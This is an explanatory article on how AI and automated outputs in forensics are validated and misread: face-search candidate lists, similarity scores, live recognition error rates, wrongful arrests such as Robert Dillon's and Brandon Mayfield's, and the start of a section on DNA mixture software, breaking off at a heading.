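# Expert oversight of AI tools in forensic investigation, and how machine-processed evidence is misread

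## What AI tools produce in a forensic investigation, and where experts come in

Forensic science uses scientific methods to answer questions in criminal investigations and trials, such as whose fingerprint is on a window or who sent a message. Police forces and laboratories now do part of this work with software. Some programs search databases of faces or fingerprints. Others calculate how strongly a DNA sample points to a suspect, sharpen images, transcribe recorded speech or sort the contents of phones. Many use artificial intelligence (AI), mostly machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Expert oversight means that a person with the right training checks the output before anyone relies on it. The checks that person can make depend on the kind of output and on how far the case has moved by the time they see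 it.

### From the scene to the courtroom

ISO 21043, the international standard for forensic work, covers the handling of evidence from the scene to the court. Its five parts deal with vocabulary, collection and storage, analysis, interpretation, and reporting, and laboratories adopt them voluntarily, according to NIST's *ISO 21043 Standards*. *Integrating AI Systems in Criminal Justice* (2025), an article by a certified fingerprint examiner, traces a fingermark through an imagined burglary case, which shows how the steps fit together.

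A crime-scene officer finds the mark, recovers it and starts the chain of custody, a dated record of each time the item is handled, transferred or stored. The operator, who runs the tool, captures the mark at 1,000 dots per inch, adjusts contrast and noise, and submits the resulting picture, called the probe image. The software locates the points where ridges end or fork and compares their pattern with a database of known prints, called the gallery. It returns a candidate list of the gallery entries most similar to the probe, ranked by a similarity score.

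An examiner trained and tested in the comparison then sets the mark beside the top candidates and forms an opinion on whose it is, which may go to court. The vocabulary part of ISO's *Forensic sciences* (2025) separates the two stages, analysis and interpretation. Analysis detects, measures or compares the properties of an item. Interpretation uses professional judgement, and sometimes statistical models, to infer what the observations mean. Software can now do some of both, and an error in analysis carries over into interpretation. For example, if the program mistakes a scratch for a ridge ending, the examiner starts from a list that the scratch helped to produce.

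The examiner then writes a report, and the investigator considers it alongside the rest of the evidence. A prosecutor decides whether to charge, and a defence lawyer may challenge the method or bring in another expert. The judge rules on whether the evidence is admissible, and a judge or jury decides on guilt. According to *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025), the expert should state how strongly the findings favour one side's account over the other's, and the judge or jury should combine that with how probable each account was given everything else they heard.

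Investigators can skip steps in real cases. A detective who runs a face search is both operator and investigator, and can go from the candidate list to an arrest without involving an examiner. Job titles do little to clarify these roles, because ISO's definition of "examiner" is broad enough to include anyone who conducts any part of an examination.

### Four kinds of output

Most misreadings start when someone takes the output as the answer to a question that the tool did not address.

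| Output | Typical tools | Question the output bears on | Question people tend to read into it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked list | Face search, fingerprint search | Which gallery entries are most similar to the probe, as this software measures similarity? | Who is this? |
| Numerical weight | DNA mixture software, automatic voice comparison | How many times more probable are the findings under one stated account than under its rival? | How likely is it that the suspect did it? |
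| Generated content | Image sharpening, speech transcription, report drafting | What picture or wording is plausible, given the input and the training examples? | What did the camera or microphone pick up? |
| Extracted or summarised records | Phone and computer parsers, language models that summarise messages | What records can the software reconstruct from the stored data? | What did the owner of the device do? |

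A search set to return ten faces will usually return ten faces whether or not the right person is in the gallery. A similarity score is not the probability that two items share a source. DNA software expresses the weight of the evidence as a likelihood ratio, which depends on choices that people make beforehand. Sallavaci points out in *Algorithms on Trial* that the analyst selects the number of contributors and users define the two accounts that the software compares.

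Generated content may contain hallucinations, which are details the source material does not support, such as a letter on a number plate that the camera never resolved. Phone records are interpretations, although they look like plain facts, because software called a parser has turned the device's raw data into readable messages and times. Even a correct record of a message does not identify who held the phone. The categories also overlap, because a language model's summary of a message archive is both extracted and generated, and a reader can misread it in both ways.

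Calling a forensic tool "AI" does not show whether it is risky or safe. *What FSSP Leaders Should Know About Artificial Intelligence*, a brief for heads of forensic laboratories from the US Forensic Technology Center of Excellence, distinguishes expert systems, for which people write explicit rules, from machine learning. Face recognition typically uses machine learning, and fingerprint search systems combine learned and older algorithms. Whether DNA mixture software counts as AI is disputed. John Buckleton, a developer of the program STRmix, wrote in 2021 that it "is not AI", because it neither learns nor makes decisions. Sallavaci notes that some definitions of AI include such statistical software.

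This dispute matters little to the person who reads the output. The brief warns that automated tools of either sort can be biased and depend heavily on their settings and on the data used to develop them. A parser that uses no machine learning can still misread a timestamp. Machine learning does change how people find the fault. A programmer can trace a wrong rule to a line of code, but a wrongly learned pattern has no such line and can often be found only through testing.

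Laboratories that handle physical evidence have been slow to adopt machine learning. Most such uses were in research and development, according to the brief, which dates from about 2023. Digital investigators have moved faster. Magnet Forensics, which sells software to digital investigators, surveyed more than 360 of them in the private sector, and 68% reported using AI in their investigations, up from 20% in 2024, according to Forensic Focus' *Magnet Forensics Shares The 2026 State Of Enterprise DFIR Report*. The survey did not cover police.

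### Leads, errors and validation

A lead, such as an anonymous tip or a candidate list, is information that helps investigators decide where to look next, but it is not itself proof. In 2016 the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) made the same distinction between investigation and prosecution. Investigators may use exploratory methods as well as established science, but forensic evidence at trial must meet a higher standard.

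The distinction holds only if police test the lead against something independent of it. If they show a witness a face that the software picked and the witness agrees, that agreement adds less than it seems to, because the software picked the face for its resemblance to the culprit. PCAST's criteria do not help at this stage. PCAST noted in a later addendum that it had not addressed the use of forensic methods in investigations, where many AI outputs enter a case.

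Tools and examiners can report a match or finding that is wrong (a false positive) or miss a true one (a false negative). Laboratories can often trade one error for the other, since a stricter threshold for declaring a match produces fewer false positives and more false negatives. Police looking for leads may reasonably tolerate many false positives to avoid missing the culprit, but tolerating as many at trial could lead to an innocent person being convicted.

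The same error rate also has different consequences in different uses. PCAST gave the example of a method with a false positive rate of 1 in 50. If an examiner applies it to one suspect whom other evidence has already singled out, and that suspect is innocent, the risk of a false match is 2%. If an operator runs it against a gallery of 10,000 strangers, it will produce about 200 false matches and at most a handful of true ones.

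Such rates come from validation, which means testing a method on material with known answers, under conditions like those of the case. If a method consists of fixed, measurable steps, researchers can test each one. For methods that depend on an examiner's judgement, PCAST called for "black-box" studies, in which many examiners decide many test cases and researchers count the errors. Swofford and Champod (2021) add in *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence* that the test samples should vary in quality as real casework does. They say developers of machine-learning tools must also keep the test samples separate from the training samples. In addition, they ask each laboratory to verify that the tool performs as expected with its own staff and procedures.

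Describing a tool as "validated" is therefore incomplete without saying who validated it and on what material. Good results on passport photographs are weak evidence that a tool will work on a dark frame from a shop camera. The Center of Excellence brief notes that many vendors run the validation studies of their own products, and advises laboratories to consider the vendor's motives. The interpretation part of ISO's international standard *Forensic sciences* (2025) requires that methods suit their intended use, but only recommends that validation studies support them.

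### The grounds for expert review

The technical reason for review is that a tool can perform well in general and still be wrong about a particular smudged mark or noisy recording. Only someone who knows the limits of the tool's validation can notice that a case lies outside them.

There is also a legal reason. A program cannot take the witness stand, and a defendant needs someone to question about how the result came about. Swofford and Champod expect experts to remain necessary in American courts however far automation goes, because the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution gives defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them. (Rules on admissibility differ between countries.)

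The ethical reason is that someone must answer for the opinion if it is wrong. In a session at the digital forensics conference DFRWS, Casey, Jones and colleagues (2026) treated evaluating and validating results as a duty the examiner cannot delegate. They saw a use for AI in generating leads and classifying documents, but not in deciding whether an image depicts a child. Formal rules on accountability are still being developed. A draft from the standards body ASTM, *New Practice for Establishing Governance for the Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, would set minimum criteria for forensic providers.

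A signature alone satisfies none of these reasons. Pugh (2024), in *Using AI in forensic science*, asked as Forensic Science Regulator for England and Wales whether practitioners are in control, or whether expert opinion might become entirely a product of AI. Osborne, in *Why Forensic Science Needs to Protect Human Intelligence*, describes how scientists can lose control. They may approve an output without fully understanding it, and fluent text feels credible even when its reasoning is wrong. Osborne's test of real oversight is whether reviewers have the ability, authority, time, training and information to challenge the tool.

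### The case for taking judgement out

Expert review helps only if the expert catches the machine's errors without adding too many new ones. The record of human examiners gives some reason to doubt that they will. PCAST recounted a 2002 study in which the FBI used DNA to recheck hairs that its scientists had matched under the microscope, and found that 11% of the matches were between hairs from different people. The first results of a later review of trial testimony about hair showed that examiners had made scientifically invalid statements in more than 95% of the cases in which they testified against a defendant. After a terrorist bombing in Spain, confirmation bias contributed to a wrong fingerprint identification and the detention of an innocent man.

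PCAST wanted forensic methods to become objective, meaning specified so fully that a machine, or a person using little or no judgement, could carry them out. Morrison (2022) makes the fullest argument for this in *Advancing a paradigm shift in evaluation of forensic evidence*. Morrison argues that examiners often cannot say accurately how they reached a conclusion, so nobody else can reproduce it, and that knowledge of the case can sway them without their noticing. Measurements and statistical models, on this argument, avoid both problems. People still make the important decision of whether the data used to build and test the system represent the relevant population and the conditions of the case. They decide this before they analyse the evidence, when they cannot know which way their decision will shift the result. *A guide to ISO 21043 forensic sciences* (Morrison, Elliot and colleagues,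 2025) guides laboratories on working this way within the new standard.

Research outside forensics supports the same conclusion. Swofford and Champod review a line of studies that began in 1954, when the psychologist Paul Meehl compared expert predictions with statistical ones. A 2000 review of 136 such studies found that the statistical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average. This is good evidence that experience doesn't guarantee an advantage. But because the studies dealt with matters such as medical diagnosis and parole violations, they are much weaker evidence that any particular program is more accurate than an examiner on a partial fingermark.

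The argument also covers fewer tools than it may seem to. Morrison's conditions are that others can inspect and reproduce the method, and that someone has validated it under the conditions of the case. Voice comparison software can meet them, but a language model's summary of a suspect's messages, which may differ on a second run, generally does not, although it is equally automatic. PCAST's reasoning against untested examiners applies equally to untested programs.

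### Degrees of reliance

Swofford and Champod argue that examiners don't have to choose between human and algorithm. They set out six levels between the two, based on the scale for self-driving cars.

| Level | What the person does | What the software does | Basis of the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No algorithm | Forms the opinion | Nothing in the evaluation | Expert opinion |
| 1: Assistance | Forms the opinion first | Optional check afterwards | Expert opinion |
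| 2: Quality control | Forms the opinion first | Compulsory check afterwards | Expert opinion, with the software's support |
| 3: Informed evaluation | Forms the opinion after seeing the output | Informs the opinion | Software output, with the expert's support |
| 4: Dominated evaluation | Checks that the tool suits the case and runs properly | Evaluates the evidence | Software output |
| 5: Algorithm only | Nothing | Evaluates the evidence | Software output |

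For fingermarks, they recommend Level 2 or 3 as the target, with Level 1 as a short trial. They consider full automation impractical for partial and degraded marks, but not for clean prints taken from known people. Complex DNA mixtures leave less choice about how much to automate, because the software performs hundreds of thousands of calculations that nobody could do by hand. A reviewer can check the inputs and assumptions but cannot redo the calculations.

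The scale measures reliance only in the evaluation. A fingerprint examiner at Level 0 may still have received the suspect's print from a database search, in which case the software helped determine whose prints were compared.

The two camps disagree about Level 3. Morrison calls it pernicious to feed a system's output into a subjective judgement and report the judgement, because the technology then gives a false impression of scientific validity. Tests of the software alone cannot establish how accurate the software and examiner are together. At Level 3 the examiner also sees the output before forming an opinion, which invites automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's answer and discount evidence against it. At Level 2 the examiner forms an opinion first, but Swofford and Champod acknowledge that the examiner then cannot use what the software measured when weighing the evidence.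 Moving up to Level 4 would meet Morrison's objection, but the expert would have to defend the software's result in court and would need to know the algorithm in depth to do so.

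## Face and fingerprint searches: how a ranked list becomes a named suspect

A database search can give investigators a name before any examiner has compared the faces or fingerprints. Both kinds of search look for resemblance, so the innocent people they return resemble the culprit, and someone who checks the result by eye is liable to confirm a false match.

### From probe image to candidate list

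A face search begins with the probe image, often a frame from a security camera. The software locates the face and may resize or enhance the picture. A neural network then converts the face into a template, a long list of numbers. Developers train the network to produce similar numbers for photographs of the same person and dissimilar numbers for photographs of different people. The system scores the similarity between the probe's template and the stored template for each picture in the gallery, then ranks the pictures by score.

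A search's results depend on its settings. In *Face Recognition* (2026), Patrick Grother of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests this software, distinguishes two modes. In the automated mode, the system's owner sets a threshold and the search returns only candidates who score above it, so it may return nobody. In the investigative mode, there is no threshold, and the search returns a fixed number of top scorers, such as eight, for a person to review. NIST gives aircraft boarding as an example of automated use and a police inquiry after a crime as an example of investigative use.

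Without a minimum similarity score, a search returns a full list even if the culprit is not in the gallery. Some face is always the most similar, just as every school has a tallest pupil whether or not anyone there is tall. Even if the culprit is in the gallery, everyone else on the list is innocent, and the culprit may rank far down.

### Why "93 percent" is not a probability

Some systems express the similarity score as a percentage, and others use different scales. Grother's slides show how four algorithms scored two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. An Idemia algorithm from 2024 scored the pair at 6,803.72 and a Paravision algorithm from 2025 scored it at 0.4118, and both results were strong matches. An NEC algorithm from 2014 failed to match the photographs, even though its score of 0.562 was higher than Paravision's.

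A score can be interpreted only after testers have measured how often two different people score that high with the same software. Different people scored as high as the two strong matches less than once in two million comparisons, and as high as the failed match about once in 500.

Even a well-measured rate of this kind is not the probability that the candidate is the culprit. The rate describes a single comparison between two different people, whereas the candidate at the top of a list is the best result from perhaps tens of millions of comparisons. The probability also depends on the other evidence in the case and on whether the culprit is in the gallery, which can't be determined from a score. A "93% match" means that two templates are close together on one developer's scale, not that there is a 7% chance of error.

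### Blur, angle and light

Most gallery pictures are mugshots or driving licence photographs, in which the person faces the camera in even light. Security camera frames are often small, dark, shadowed or taken from above, and each defect makes the template less reliable. According to technical guidance from OSAC, a US body that develops forensic standards, current systems typically work better with 64 to 128 pixels between the centres of the eyes, and 64 is enough only under ideal conditions. The guidance appears in the *First Amended Complaint* (2026), which the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and its co-counsel filed for Robert Dillon, a Florida man whom police arrested after a face search.

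Grother shows that a poor image can produce false matches as well as fail to find the culprit. When the software compared faces only 32 by 24 pixels in size, it gave high scores to pictures of different people. When the head was turned away from the camera, the software missed more true matches and accepted more false ones. An operator who submits a poor image may therefore put an innocent person's liberty at risk.

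### How accurate the searches are in tests

NIST runs an ongoing public test of one-to-many searches, in which it tries developers' algorithms on photographs the developers have not seen. The largest mugshot test uses a gallery of 12 million people. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that it had come first in all the mugshot categories, including this one, but a ranking does not give an error rate.

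ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reported that NEC's software missed the right person in 0.15% of searches, at a false positive rate of 0.001. At that rate, when the person sought was not in the gallery, one search in a thousand still returned somebody above the threshold. Developers can reduce one type of error by accepting more of the other, so both rates are needed to judge the software's accuracy.

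These results depend on the pictures used. According to NEC's *NIST Validation*, an earlier NEC algorithm missed 0.17% of people in the 2022 mugshot test but about seven times as many (1.20%) when the probe images came from webcams. NIST (2019) found that for at least 5% of images, the search often ranked the right person first but with a score too weak to separate true matches from false ones, so a human had to decide. Algorithms have improved a good deal since then.

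Grother demonstrated how much face recognition algorithms have improved by adding a 2004 portrait of himself to a gallery of 12 million other people and searching it with ten algorithms. They ranked him first, with high scores, when given a photograph taken in full profile ten years later and a driving licence picture from 2021. With a few harder photographs, the search still failed to place the right face in the top 50. Grother says a search will succeed every time if the algorithm is recent and among the best, the person is in the gallery, the gallery photograph is not too old, nobody has manipulated the image, and its quality is within the range the software can handle. Even then, there are exceptions, including twins.

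A detective with a grainy frame of an unknown man can't know whether the second condition holds, and can often see that the last one doesn't. Whether the first holds depends on the agency's contract, and Grother lists the use of outdated algorithms as a separate risk. A vendor's place in this year's rankings is therefore a poor guide to a search that an agency ran years ago on older software.

### How many lookalikes a large gallery holds

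Florida's police search a shared system called FACES, or FACESNXT, which the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office runs. According to the complaint, it held more than 38.5 million images in 2022. The arithmetic below uses that number, but the other figures are illustrative and do not describe the Florida system's performance.

Suppose the operator sets a threshold at which two different people falsely match once in a million comparisons. Grother uses the same rate to track progress in one-to-one checks, such as comparing a traveller with a passport photo. But a search of 38.5 million images involves 38.5 million comparisons, so it produces about 38 false matches on average.

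Suppose also that there is a 45% chance that the culprit is in the gallery and scores above the threshold. When that happens, the culprit is one of about 39 candidates. The probability that a candidate picked at random from the list is the culprit is then

0.45 × (1 ÷ 39.5) ≈ 0.011, or about 1%.

The top candidate on the list is more likely to be the culprit than one picked at random, because a true match usually scores higher than a lookalike. In this example, the culprit is on the list in only 45% of searches, so the top candidate cannot be right more often than that. If the culprit ranked first in nine out of ten of the searches in which he appeared, the top candidate would be right about 40% of the time (0.45 × 0.9). The top candidate's advantage shrinks when the probe image is blurred, because the culprit's own photograph no longer stands out from the rest.

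A stricter threshold would remove most of the lookalikes. At the rate in the NEC result, only one in a thousand searches for people who aren't in the database would return a false candidate. But a stricter threshold would also miss some true matches from poor-quality video frames, so investigators often prefer a ranked list. The list gives them more names, but nearly all of the extra names belong to innocent people.

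A larger gallery also tends to produce closer lookalikes. The closest stranger among 38.5 million images will usually resemble the culprit more than the closest among 10,000. The larger gallery will also contain siblings and twins of many offenders. Grother cites siblings, twins and people recorded under two identities as reasons why some false matches score as high as true ones.

### One trial, two error rates

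Police in Western Australia tested live facial recognition between June and October 2026. Cameras on or near a marked van scanned the faces of passers-by and checked them against an alert list of people the police were looking for. Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* reports 1,380,882 faces scanned, 292 alerts and 9 incorrect alerts. These totals replace the interim figures discussed in Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*, which were about 905,000 scans, 209 alerts and 8 errors.

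The force gives its error rate as 0.00065%, which is 9 errors divided by the number of faces scanned. Those 9 errors are 3.1% of the alerts, or about one in 32.

| Stage of the trial | Incorrect alerts | As a share of faces scanned | As a share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim | 8 | 0.0009% | 3.8% |
| Final | 9 | 0.00065% | 3.1% |

Both rates are correct. A commuter needs the first to know the risk of being wrongly flagged while walking past the van, while an officer who has just received an alert needs the second to decide how to approach the person. The first rate makes any system that scans crowds look accurate, because almost nobody in a crowd is on the list. Even a camera that never raised an alert would have an error rate of zero by that measure. Neither rate counts people on the list who walked past without setting off an alert.

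The trial also shows how much the size of the gallery matters. The alert list held only about 4,000 people, according to Biometric Update's *Western Australia's LFR trial draws criticism over privacy risks, limited consultation*. If the list stayed that size, the system made about 5.5 billion comparisons and produced one false alert for about every 600 million. At the one-in-a-million rate in the illustration above, it would have produced about 5,500 false alerts instead of 9. The police had chosen a conservative threshold and could place their cameras to get usable pictures, but investigators who search with a frame from a stranger's security camera cannot control how the picture was taken.

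The consequences of an error differ too. In the trial, an officer could speak to the person on the spot and check who they were, and the force's rules say that an alert alone is not grounds for arrest. When police search for an unknown suspect in a recorded image, the person matched may live hundreds of miles away and learn of the match only when a deputy arrives with a warrant.

### Robert Dillon

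Robert Dillon, a commercial crabber from Fort Myers, Florida, found out this way that police still suspected him. The account below comes from his lawyers' complaint, so it gives his side of the dispute. Claims made "upon information and belief" are ones his lawyers believe but have not confirmed.

On the night of 2 November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach asked a girl under twelve to leave with him. She refused and called her mother, and the man left. The next morning an officer photographed a computer screen showing the restaurant's security footage. Dillon's lawyers believe these photographs, in which the man's face was partly in shadow and turned from the camera, later served as the probe images.

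The lead investigator spoke to the restaurant's manager, who had worked that night but was busy and had not seen or heard everything. The manager called the man a regular customer. The investigator searched local booking photographs and the county's sex offender register without success, then sent neighbouring agencies a bulletin with the man's picture.

On 15 December a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office replied. According to the investigator's notes, a face search had found "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon. The lawyers believe that the sergeant did not warn that this was only a lead or disclose how many other candidates the search had returned. They do not identify the software.

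The investigator called Dillon the same day. Dillon says he denied any involvement, told the investigator he had never been to Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles away, and described a scar running from his hairline to his nose. The lawyers allege that the investigator never recorded the call.

On 10 January 2024 another officer showed the manager six photographs, first one at a time and then together. She picked Dillon's and wrote that she was "100% percent sure". No one showed the girl any photographs. Two days later, a search of licence plate readers found no trace of either of Dillon's vehicles in the county from the day before the incident to the day after.

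The file then shows no activity for six months. On 31 July the investigator asked for a warrant, and a judge signed it the next day. The application cited the 93% figure and the manager's choice. According to the complaint, the application left out the plate search, Dillon's denial, the distance to his home and the fact that the suspect was a regular customer. A deputy arrested Dillon on 26 August, and he spent the night in custody. Prosecutors dropped all charges on 24 October.

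Jacksonville Beach police have responded that they submit all warrant requests to the State Attorney's Office, which decides whether to go ahead. The sheriff whose office ran the search said that if an officer offered a face search result as grounds for arrest, "I would probably kick you out of my office". The police department's written policy also called such results leads and told officers to rely on the "agency's own identity determination". The policy did not explain what that meant, so an officer could reasonably think a photo line-up was enough.

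A competent operator would have asked for the original video before searching, measured the distance between the eyes, and perhaps refused to run the search. A facial examiner would have looked for the scar. If the picture was too poor to show such a prominent scar, it was probably too poor to identify anyone. The most useful checks required no knowledge of faces. A man who lives 300 miles from a restaurant is unlikely to be a regular there. Dillon's lawyers think the suspect had ordered through an app, because he collected his food without ordering at the counter. If so, the restaurant's records might have led to the suspect's name. Earlier footage of a regular customer might also have provided a better picture. The plate search was weaker evidence, since Dillon could have travelled in another car, but a judge should have heard about it.

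### Why the line-up repeated the error

The manager's confidence was not separate confirmation of the software's result, although it looked like it. We can see why by comparing how two innocent men fare in a line-up when they came under suspicion in different ways.

A mistaken tip from a neighbour leads police to the first man. In a fair line-up of six, he looks no more like the culprit than the others do, so a witness who feels bound to choose will pick him about one time in six. Suppose witnesses pick a real culprit 80% of the time. A suspect is then about five times as likely to be picked if he is guilty as if he is innocent (a likelihood ratio of 0.8 ÷ 0.17), which makes the pick useful evidence but far from proof.

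A face search leads police to the second man because he looks like the culprit. Police choose the other five photographs, known as fillers, for their resemblance to him, so the fillers will usually look less like the culprit than he does. If a witness picks him 60% of the time, the likelihood ratio falls to 1.3 and the pick is nearly worthless. The witness may still be honest and have an excellent memory, because remembering the culprit's face well makes it easier to pick out the lookalike.

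An officer who compares the candidate's photograph with the security footage faces the same difficulty. According to the complaint, police arrested Nijeer Parks in New Jersey and Alonzo Sawyer in Maryland after an officer had confirmed a false match by eye. Evidence can corroborate a face search only if it would probably have been different for an innocent lookalike. Phone location, payment records and an employer's time sheets meet that test, but a second opinion on the same face generally doesn't.

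### Jalil Richardson and the count of known cases

The same sheriff's office was involved in the arrest of Jalil Richardson. In April 2025 a man in Jacksonville bought a car from a stranger in a grocery store car park and found out it was stolen. Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* reports that a face search using security footage flagged Richardson as an "85 percent match". The only other investigative step it identifies is a photo line-up shown to the witness and his brother. Richardson lived 400 miles away in Charlotte, North Carolina, and time cards showed that he was at work during the sale. He spent 33 days in custody there and another 53 in Jacksonville before prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2026. He lost his job, his home and custody of two of his children. The sheriff's office denies that the face search was the deciding factor. A competent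 investigator would have checked where Richardson was on the day of the sale before asking for a warrant, and a call to his employer could have been enough to find out.

In its July 2026 complaint, the ACLU counted 15 publicly known cases in the United States in which police wrongly arrested someone after relying on an incorrect face search. More than half involved a photo line-up in which the witness chose the lookalike. The count can't be turned into a national error rate without the total number of searches or of arrests that followed them. It is also probably too low, because cases can take years to become public. Police in St Louis arrested Christopher Gatlin in August 2021, but his case became public only in January 2025. Police arrested Kimberlee Williams in Oklahoma on a Maryland warrant in June 2021, and her case became public only in April 2026. People who pleaded guilty or never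 learned that police had used a face search are unlikely to appear in the count.

A correct face match can still lead to a wrongful arrest. Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* describes a case that came to light in October 2026. A sex offender had sent an undercover officer two photographs copied from another man's Facebook page. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office searched FACESNXT with them and arrested the man in the pictures, a supermarket assistant manager. The software seems to have matched the face correctly, but the police wrongly assumed that the man in the photographs had sent them. Even the best facial examiner would have confirmed the match. It would have been more useful to check who controlled the account that sent the photographs, through its login records or the phone used to access it.

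### The police case for searching

Police value these searches because they can produce a name when there is no other lead. The investigator in Dillon's case had already tried booking photographs and the sex offender register. Without a face search, the investigator could only wait for the suspect to return or work more slowly through restaurant records and old footage. A correct lead at that point could have protected other children.

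The figures for live facial recognition are the easiest to interpret. Police mostly use these systems to find people whose identity they already know, so officers can verify an alert within minutes. Western Australia's trial led to 122 arrests, and officers identified 146 registered sex offenders and checked on the welfare of 10 people. According to Eurasia Review, the UK Home Office has reported that live facial recognition helped London's Metropolitan Police locate people in cases associated with 962 arrests in the year to September 2025.

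Searches for unknown suspects are more common and harder to assess. Eurasia Review, citing the same Home Office consultation, reports that British police run more than 25,000 a month on their national database. In Florida, 221 agencies can search FACESNXT, which according to Biometric Update now holds about 15 million mugshots and 25 million licence photographs. Numbers this large make it plausible that wrongful arrests are rare relative to searches, but they measure only how much police use the tool. To learn how well it works, police would have to record how often a search led to the right person, how often it led to the wrong one, and what evidence distinguished the two.

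The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office says that results are "never 'matches'" and that failures to investigate independently are "a people problem". The Florida cases largely support this, because ordinary detective work could have cleared each man. The defence is weaker where the software or the operator supplies a percentage that encourages investigators to treat a candidate as a match. It also assumes that a careful person who looks at the candidate will notice when the software is wrong, and the best-documented fingerprint error in the United States casts doubt on this.

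### Brandon Mayfield

On 11 March 2004 terrorists bombed commuter trains in Madrid, killing about 200 people and injuring more than 1,400. Spanish police found fingerprints on a bag of detonators and asked for help through Interpol. Eight days after the bombings, the FBI wrongly identified one of the prints as that of Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), by the US Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, reconstructs the error.

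The search worked much like a face search, except that an examiner prepared the input by hand. He marked seven points where a ridge appeared to end or fork and ran them against the FBI's database, which held the prints of more than 47 million people. The system returned 20 candidates, including Mayfield. After a side-by-side comparison, the examiner concluded that the print was Mayfield's. A second examiner verified the conclusion, and a unit chief agreed.

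The FBI put Mayfield under 24-hour surveillance. It learned that he was Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody dispute, but found nothing specifically linking him to the attacks. On 13 April the Spanish laboratory reported that its own comparison was negative. The FBI sent an examiner to Madrid to explain the identification, and on 6 May it arrested Mayfield as a material witness, meaning someone whose testimony a court may need. On 19 May an expert appointed by the court also concluded that the print was his. The same day, the Spanish police told the FBI that it belonged to an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud. Mayfield was held for 14 days, and the FBI later apologised.

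Four experienced examiners had made the same mistake. One cause was a chance resemblance of a kind that large databases make likely. Ten of the points that the FBI used to identify Mayfield also fitted Daoud's finger in position, direction and the number of ridges between them. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General found no report of two people's prints agreeing on more than eight or nine points in sequence. The court's expert later said he had never seen or read of different people sharing even eight.

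The database had worked as designed. It returns the prints most similar to the one submitted, and if the true source is missing, those are the prints most likely to confuse an examiner. An innocent suspect whom detectives find by other means would have a similar print only by chance. Ken Smith, who spent 14 years on a board that investigated complaints about certified examiners, told the inquiry that he had come across 25 to 30 wrong identifications, and that all but one had started with a computer search. His recollection fits this explanation, but it doesn't give an error rate because it leaves out how many correct identifications began the same way.

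The other main cause was circular reasoning. Once Mayfield's clear print was beside the smudged one, the first examiner began to see Mayfield's features in the smudge. He reinterpreted five of the seven points he had originally marked, each time bringing them closer to Mayfield's print. Daoud's print later showed that the original reading had been right for four of those five. The examiner also raised the total from 10 points to 15 by charting five that had no counterpart on Daoud's finger and little or no support in the smudged print itself.

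He and the unit chief also relied on much smaller details, such as pores and tiny dots between ridges. The unit chief found one pair of dots "very persuasive". The dots appeared in a rolled print from Mayfield's military service, but not in a flat print of the same finger taken the same day, nor in one from his arrest as a teenager. The examiners counted small details that agreed and attributed those that disagreed to distortion.

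An international panel that the FBI convened shortly after the error gave a somewhat different explanation. It blamed the persuasive power of the computer match, the pressure of a famous case and the fact that the later examiners knew the first one's conclusion. The Inspector General, who had more time and more material, rejected excessive faith in the search technology as a cause. The office also found too little evidence that pressure or the lack of independent verification had caused this error, although it thought both could cause others. On this account, the examiners did a long and detailed comparison of their own rather than simply deferring to the machine, but the print they compared was one the machine had selected for its resemblance.

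The court's expert knew that the FBI had identified Mayfield, and he described his mind as moving "toward agreement" with the FBI. His error is sometimes taken as proof that even an independent check would have failed, but it doesn't show how an examiner who didn't know the earlier result would have decided.

A competent check could have caught the mistake without any new technology. If the first examiner had written down what he saw before the search and compared his notes with the final chart, he would have found that most of his original points had changed and that every change favoured a match with Mayfield. Checking Mayfield's other prints would have eliminated the persuasive dots as evidence. Under the laboratory's rule, one unexplained difference rules out an identification, and the examiners had only weak explanations for several differences. Another national laboratory had also compared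 the same two prints and reached the opposite conclusion more than three weeks before the arrest. That should have prompted a fresh examination, preferably by someone who did not know which laboratory had reached which conclusion.

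## DNA mixture software: what the number says and what the analyst decides

Face and fingerprint searches give investigators names, whereas DNA mixture software usually starts with a suspect the police already have and calculates how strongly a sample supports the claim that it contains that person's DNA. The result can be in the millions or billions, and people easily mistake it for the probability of guilt. It also depends on choices that the DNA analyst (the examiner in this field) and the laboratory make before the software runs.

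### Overlapping, missing and spurious signals

A forensic DNA profile usually covers 20 to 24 places on the genome, called loci. At each locus a short sequence repeats, and the number of repeats varies from person to person. Analysts call each variant an allele and name it after its number of repeats. A person inherits one allele from each parent, so they have one or two different alleles at each locus. The laboratory makes millions of copies of the DNA and plots them on a chart, where each allele appears as a peak. The height of a peak, measured in relative fluorescence units (rfu), roughly reflects how much DNA with that allele was in the sample.

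Suppose two people touched a door handle and the chart has four peaks at one locus, for alleles 12, 13, 14 and 15. There are six ways to divide those alleles between a first and a second person. If 20 loci look like this, there are 6²⁰ ways, or more than three million billion. Peak heights narrow the options. If 12 and 13 are tall and 14 and 15 are short, the tall pair probably belongs to whoever left more DNA.

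Real charts are messier. If both people have allele 12, their signals overlap in a single peak, and the mixture may appear to come from fewer people than it does. When there is very little DNA, an allele may not register (drop-out). A stray fragment can add an allele that none of the contributors has (drop-in). The copying process also produces small false peaks called stutter, usually one repeat shorter than the real allele. A stutter peak can look just like a real allele from someone who left very little DNA.

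These problems have grown as methods have become more sensitive, according to *DNA Mixture Interpretation*, a NIST review of the field (Butler, Iyer and colleagues, 2024). Laboratories can now get a profile from a few skin cells, but two tests of the same tiny mixture may produce different charts.

With older statistical methods, the analyst decided whether the suspect was included in the mixture and then estimated what share of the population would also be included. That calculation fails if alleles have dropped out. *First impressions matter*, a 2025 article on forensic statistics, reports that critics also complained that the estimate could be biased if the analyst had already settled on one interpretation of the mixture.

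### How the software weighs the possibilities

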